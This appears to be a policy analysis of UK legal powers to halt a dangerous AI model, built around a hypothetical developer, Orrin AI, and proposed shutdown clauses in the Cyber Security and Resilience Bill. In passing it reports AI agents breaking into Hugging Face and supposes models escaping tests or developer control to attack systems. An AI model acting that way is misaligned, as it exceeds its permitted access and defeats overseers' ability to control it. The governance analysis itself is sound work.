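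Other parliamentarians had been pressing the government for months. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

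In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". Neither statement commits the government to creating a power to halt a model.

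By convention, the government has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027. Byrne got an earlier response in person on 30 November, when he asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which AISI reports evidence that this practice is accelerating development and calls its eventual extent "highly uncertain".

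Byrne thought Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the main one is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and Burnham wants other nations to agree to it. Such a principle might shape a future law, but no minister could use it to order a shutdown.

### A dangerous model near Leeds

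Suppose an invented American company, Orrin AI, trains a model in Texas and runs it in a British company's data centre near Leeds. AISI tests the model with Orrin's consent. On 7 December 2026, AISI tells ministers that the model can attack hospital computer networks with almost no human help. Orrin disputes the result and keeps the model online. Nobody has yet used it for an attack.

Three general statutes might seem to help. The Information Commissioner could act too, but only over personal data.

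| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | A Secretary of State | A court, at the request of the regulator Ofcom |
| Trigger | An emergency that has begun or is about to begin | Someone gains control of a company or asset, creating a risk to national security | An online service breaches its duties |
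| Speed | Hours | Up to 30 working days to screen a notified deal, and longer for a full assessment | Usually months, less for an interim order |
| Cost of disobedience | Up to three months in prison, or a fine | Up to five years in prison, and penalties up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million | Fines for the service of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million; contempt of court for defying an order |

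### Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary laws without waiting for Parliament. The Act's definition of an emergency includes an event or situation that "threatens serious damage to human welfare" in the UK or one of its regions. The damage must involve one of several listed harms, such as loss of life, damage to property, or disruption of health services, energy supplies or communications. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also counts.

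An attack on hospitals would clearly count as an emergency under the Act. A model's ability to carry one out is a less clear case, because the Act requires that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". Orrin would say that nothing has happened and that AISI has no evidence of a planned attack. Ministers would have a good reply, because the Act's definition of an emergency includes a situation that threatens serious damage. On that reading, the emergency is the public's access to a model that can disable hospitals. But ministers would need convincing evidence that someone was likely to use it this way, and their argument would be much weaker for a half-trained model that might acquire the ability later.

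Ministers must also be satisfied that new regulations are necessary and that the need is urgent. Existing law counts as inadequate if relying on it would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. This would be one of the easier tests to meet, because no other statute lets ministers directly switch off Orrin's model.

Once the tests are met, emergency regulations can make "provision of any kind that could be made by Act of Parliament", with some exceptions, such as outlawing strikes. They can confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, and prohibit specified activities. Ministers could order the data centre's owner to disconnect Orrin's servers and send officials in if the owner refused. They could also seize the copy of the weights in Leeds, forbid staff in Britain from using the model, or stop a training run there. The measures must be appropriate and in due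 proportion to the emergency.

The ability to send officials in matters because the criminal penalties are light. Regulations under the Act cannot create an offence carrying more than three months in prison. A large company might accept a fine and keep running its model, but it could not do so once officials had unplugged the servers.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If ministers made them on Monday 7 December and laid them the same day, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of Sunday 13 December. If approved, they would last 30 days, until the end of 5 January 2027, though Parliament could amend or cancel them sooner. Ministers could make new regulations when these expired, but would have to show again that an emergency existed, which would become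 harder with each month that passed without an attack.

Orrin or the data centre's owner could ask the High Court for judicial review. Under the Human Rights Act, the court can quash emergency regulations that interfere disproportionately with property or free expression, although judges tend to defer to ministers on national security. Orrin's best argument might be that a narrower measure, such as disabling the model's hacking tools, would be enough.

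No government is known to have used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers preferred public-health legislation and a new Act of Parliament. Parliament can pass an Act in a single day, as it did on Saturday 12 April 2025 to let ministers direct British Steel to keep its blast furnaces running. It could pass a similar Act to shut down a model, and British courts, unlike American courts, could not strike it down. That speed also gives Orrin an argument against emergency regulations, since ministers would have to explain why they could not wait until Parliament met.

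### Why takeover law and website blocking fit badly

The National Security and Investment Act lets the government block, undo or attach conditions to acquisitions that threaten national security. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of certain companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. If a hostile state's investment fund tried to buy the data centre's owner, ministers could stop the sale. But Orrin developed its own model and no one has bought the company, so the danger AISI found does not come from an acquisition.

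The Act covers assets as well as company shares, and those assets include software and other valuable information. Ministers first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could similarly forbid Orrin to license its weights to a particular buyer for use in Britain.

Ministers might also argue that Orrin acquired an asset when it rented the servers near Leeds, since a person can gain control of an asset under the Act by obtaining a right to use it. This argument would be weak, because a customer who buys computing as a service may get no right over particular machines. The risk must also arise from the acquisition itself, and Orrin's model would be just as dangerous on servers it had owned for years.

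Ofcom can use the Online Safety Act against services that have no servers in Britain. If a service breaches its duties and other measures are not enough, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with it. If this would not prevent significant harm to people in the UK, the court can order internet providers and app stores to impede access to the service.

However, the Act regulates online content such as terrorist material, fraud and images of child abuse. It covers a chatbot if, for example, users can share its output with one another on the service or if it searches multiple websites. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even then, Ofcom could act only if a provider breached those duties, and a model's skill at attacking hospitals is not in itself illegal content. A court order would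 restrict access only for people in the UK. The servers near Leeds could keep serving customers abroad, and Orrin's own staff could keep using the model.

### The shutdown clause that MPs and peers proposed

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the UK's 2018 network and information systems regulations, which require operators of essential services such as water and transport to protect their computers. The BCS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would extend those rules to data centres. This made the bill a convenient place to propose an AI shutdown power.

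Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a clause on "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State power to "direct the shutdown of" data centres, or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". *Alex Sobel's amendment* (Sobel, 2026) lists 11 co-sponsors from several parties, including the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne. The Commons debated new clauses to the Bill on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Sobel's clause was not in the text that reached the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in August.

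Both versions require an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that "there is a security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, that an AI system caused or contributed to it, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

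Orrin's model would not meet this test on 7 December, because it has not compromised anything. Like the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, the clause would not let the government act until an incident had occurred, even if reliable tests had shown the danger. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act could be made earlier, because a threat of damage can be enough.

The two versions treat unreleased models differently. Sobel's applies only if the AI system behind the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so it would not cover a model that a company used only internally. Lord Clement-Jones's text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers an emergency caused by a system "operating from data centres". If an unreleased model escaped from a test and broke into a power company's systems, the minister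 could shut down the data centre it ran in. That would also stop any training run in the same building, but the clause gives the minister no power to stop a run merely because the finished model might be dangerous.

Neither version is a permanent ban, but a shutdown could last a long time because the clause sets no maximum period, and the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming. The minister would have to send Parliament a report within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials closed premises or turned systems off to enforce the rules, the company could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

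The enforcement provisions have flaws that parliamentary drafters could easily fix. Sobel's clause would create an offence without stating a punishment. Lord Clement-Jones added a penalty of up to two years in prison and extended the duties from data centre operators to AI providers. But in both versions the offence is failing to meet requirements such as installing shutdown equipment and holding regular emergency exercises, and neither clearly makes it a crime to ignore the shutdown order itself. Adding the penalties also changed the numbering, so three of his cross-references point to the wrong subsections.

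The clause would only permit regulations that create the power, so there would be a further delay after the Bill became law while ministers wrote those regulations.

### The government's October clause

On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. By 12 October the emphasis had moved to learning from incidents. Narayan spoke of identifying near misses, reducing AI-driven risk in organisations and investigating AI incidents properly.

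The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. But Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

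The clause could reach foreign developers through the Bill's rules on critical suppliers. Regulators could designate a company as critical if an essential service depended on it heavily enough. Smith argues that the Bill could cover an AI developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, or built a product on its open-weight model. Before October it was unclear how far the Bill covered AI. In August Baroness Kidron had tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and large language models.

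Neither description of the government's clause includes a power to forbid a model. A company could face a sanction for refusing an inspection, but one that cooperated and got an alarming result could keep its model on sale unless some other power applied. The clause would still be valuable because it could give AISI, which now depends on goodwill, a legal right to examine at least some models. Inspections might also produce the evidence ministers would need to make emergency regulations.

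Part 4 of the Bill comes closer to a block. It would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to government amendments in UK Parliament's list of 26 August. The data centre near Leeds would probably be a regulated organisation, so the minister might tell its owner to disconnect Orrin's servers. The minister could also tell a hospital or power company to stop using the model.

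This would stretch a power meant to protect computer systems from attack. Using it against the data centre would be easiest to defend if the model were already attacking other systems from there. If the only problem were what Orrin's customers might do with the model, the data centre's owner could object that its own systems were secure.

Parliament might not see such a direction in full. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions even if the government removed sensitive passages, and the minister said yes. Spencer later complained that a letter from the minister differed slightly from this answer, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). In the letter, the minister described sharing copies as the government's "default position",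 which leaves room for exceptions.

### What had become law by December

None of this was in force at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can receive royal assent. The inspection power would then still need the promised consultation and secondary legislation.

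The Bill would also require data centre operators and other regulated companies to report serious cyber incidents to their regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. These reports would help ministers once an attack had begun, but the owner of the data centre near Leeds would have no incident to report on the day AISI completed its tests.

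Some peers think the Bill is too weak even as ordinary cybersecurity law. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Lords' National Resilience Committee found it fell short of the security standards the country needs. *Guardrails for growth*, published a month after the government tabled its clause, still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment as a gap.

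### Shutting down machines while the developers are abroad

Orrin could respond to the shutdown of a data centre near Leeds by sending its British customers' requests to servers in Ireland or Texas, and many customers might notice only a slight delay. This ability to reroute requests is the main practical objection to a British power over data centres, and it also limits what emergency regulations could achieve. *Guardrails for growth* observes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach".

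That phrase is too strong. Parliament can regulate foreign companies that serve people in Britain, as the Online Safety Act does. Many of them have offices, staff or bank accounts in Britain, so a court could enforce a fine. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London, although its American parent company could move work elsewhere. It is harder to compel a foreign company to stop a computation abroad. The UK could fine Orrin for serving British customers and have internet providers block its website, but it could not switch off the servers in Texas or stop the next training run there.

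Control over British machines would matter most when no cooperative developer could shut the model down. Suppose criminals rented servers in Manchester and used them to run an open-weight model that attacked hospitals. The model's developer could not turn off that copy, but the data centre's owner could. The same would be true of an AI agent that escaped its developer's control and ran on British servers. Shutting down those servers would interrupt an attack but not end the danger, because copies in other countries would be unaffected.

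A shutdown could also hurt the country that ordered it. Smith argues that the UK has no domestic developer of general-purpose frontier models, and that British companies need prompt access to foreign ones to defend themselves. Smith gives the example of a flaw in the programming language PHP that was found with OpenAI's tools. Experts estimate that 70% of websites use PHP. Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

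Those figures are weaker evidence against a new power than they first appear. The UK had no frontier AI law when the delays occurred, so one cannot have caused the 7%. The extra delays in the EU may roughly indicate how much stricter rules delay releases, but other EU laws could also explain them. A power reserved for catastrophic emergencies would probably deter fewer releases than mandatory inspection of every model. Smith's objection is therefore stronger against the government's clause than against the last-resort one.

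*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related criticism that British companies also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. If a hospital had built its appointment system on Orrin's model, a minister would have to weigh the danger of an attack against the harm of cutting the hospital off. The emergency exercises in the last-resort clause would test whether data centres and AI providers could carry out a shutdown, but would not require their customers to have a substitute. British customers already face this risk from abroad. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June because of an American order, they lost access too, and no British minister had any say in it.

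Narayan accepts that the UK cannot solve the problem alone. In his October speech, he pointed to the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, which Burnham intends to use to discuss AI. The committee hopes the presidency will lead to a global convention on AI safety. A convention could help with Orrin's servers in Texas if the United States agreed to act on a British warning, but an American authority would still need the legal power to switch them off.
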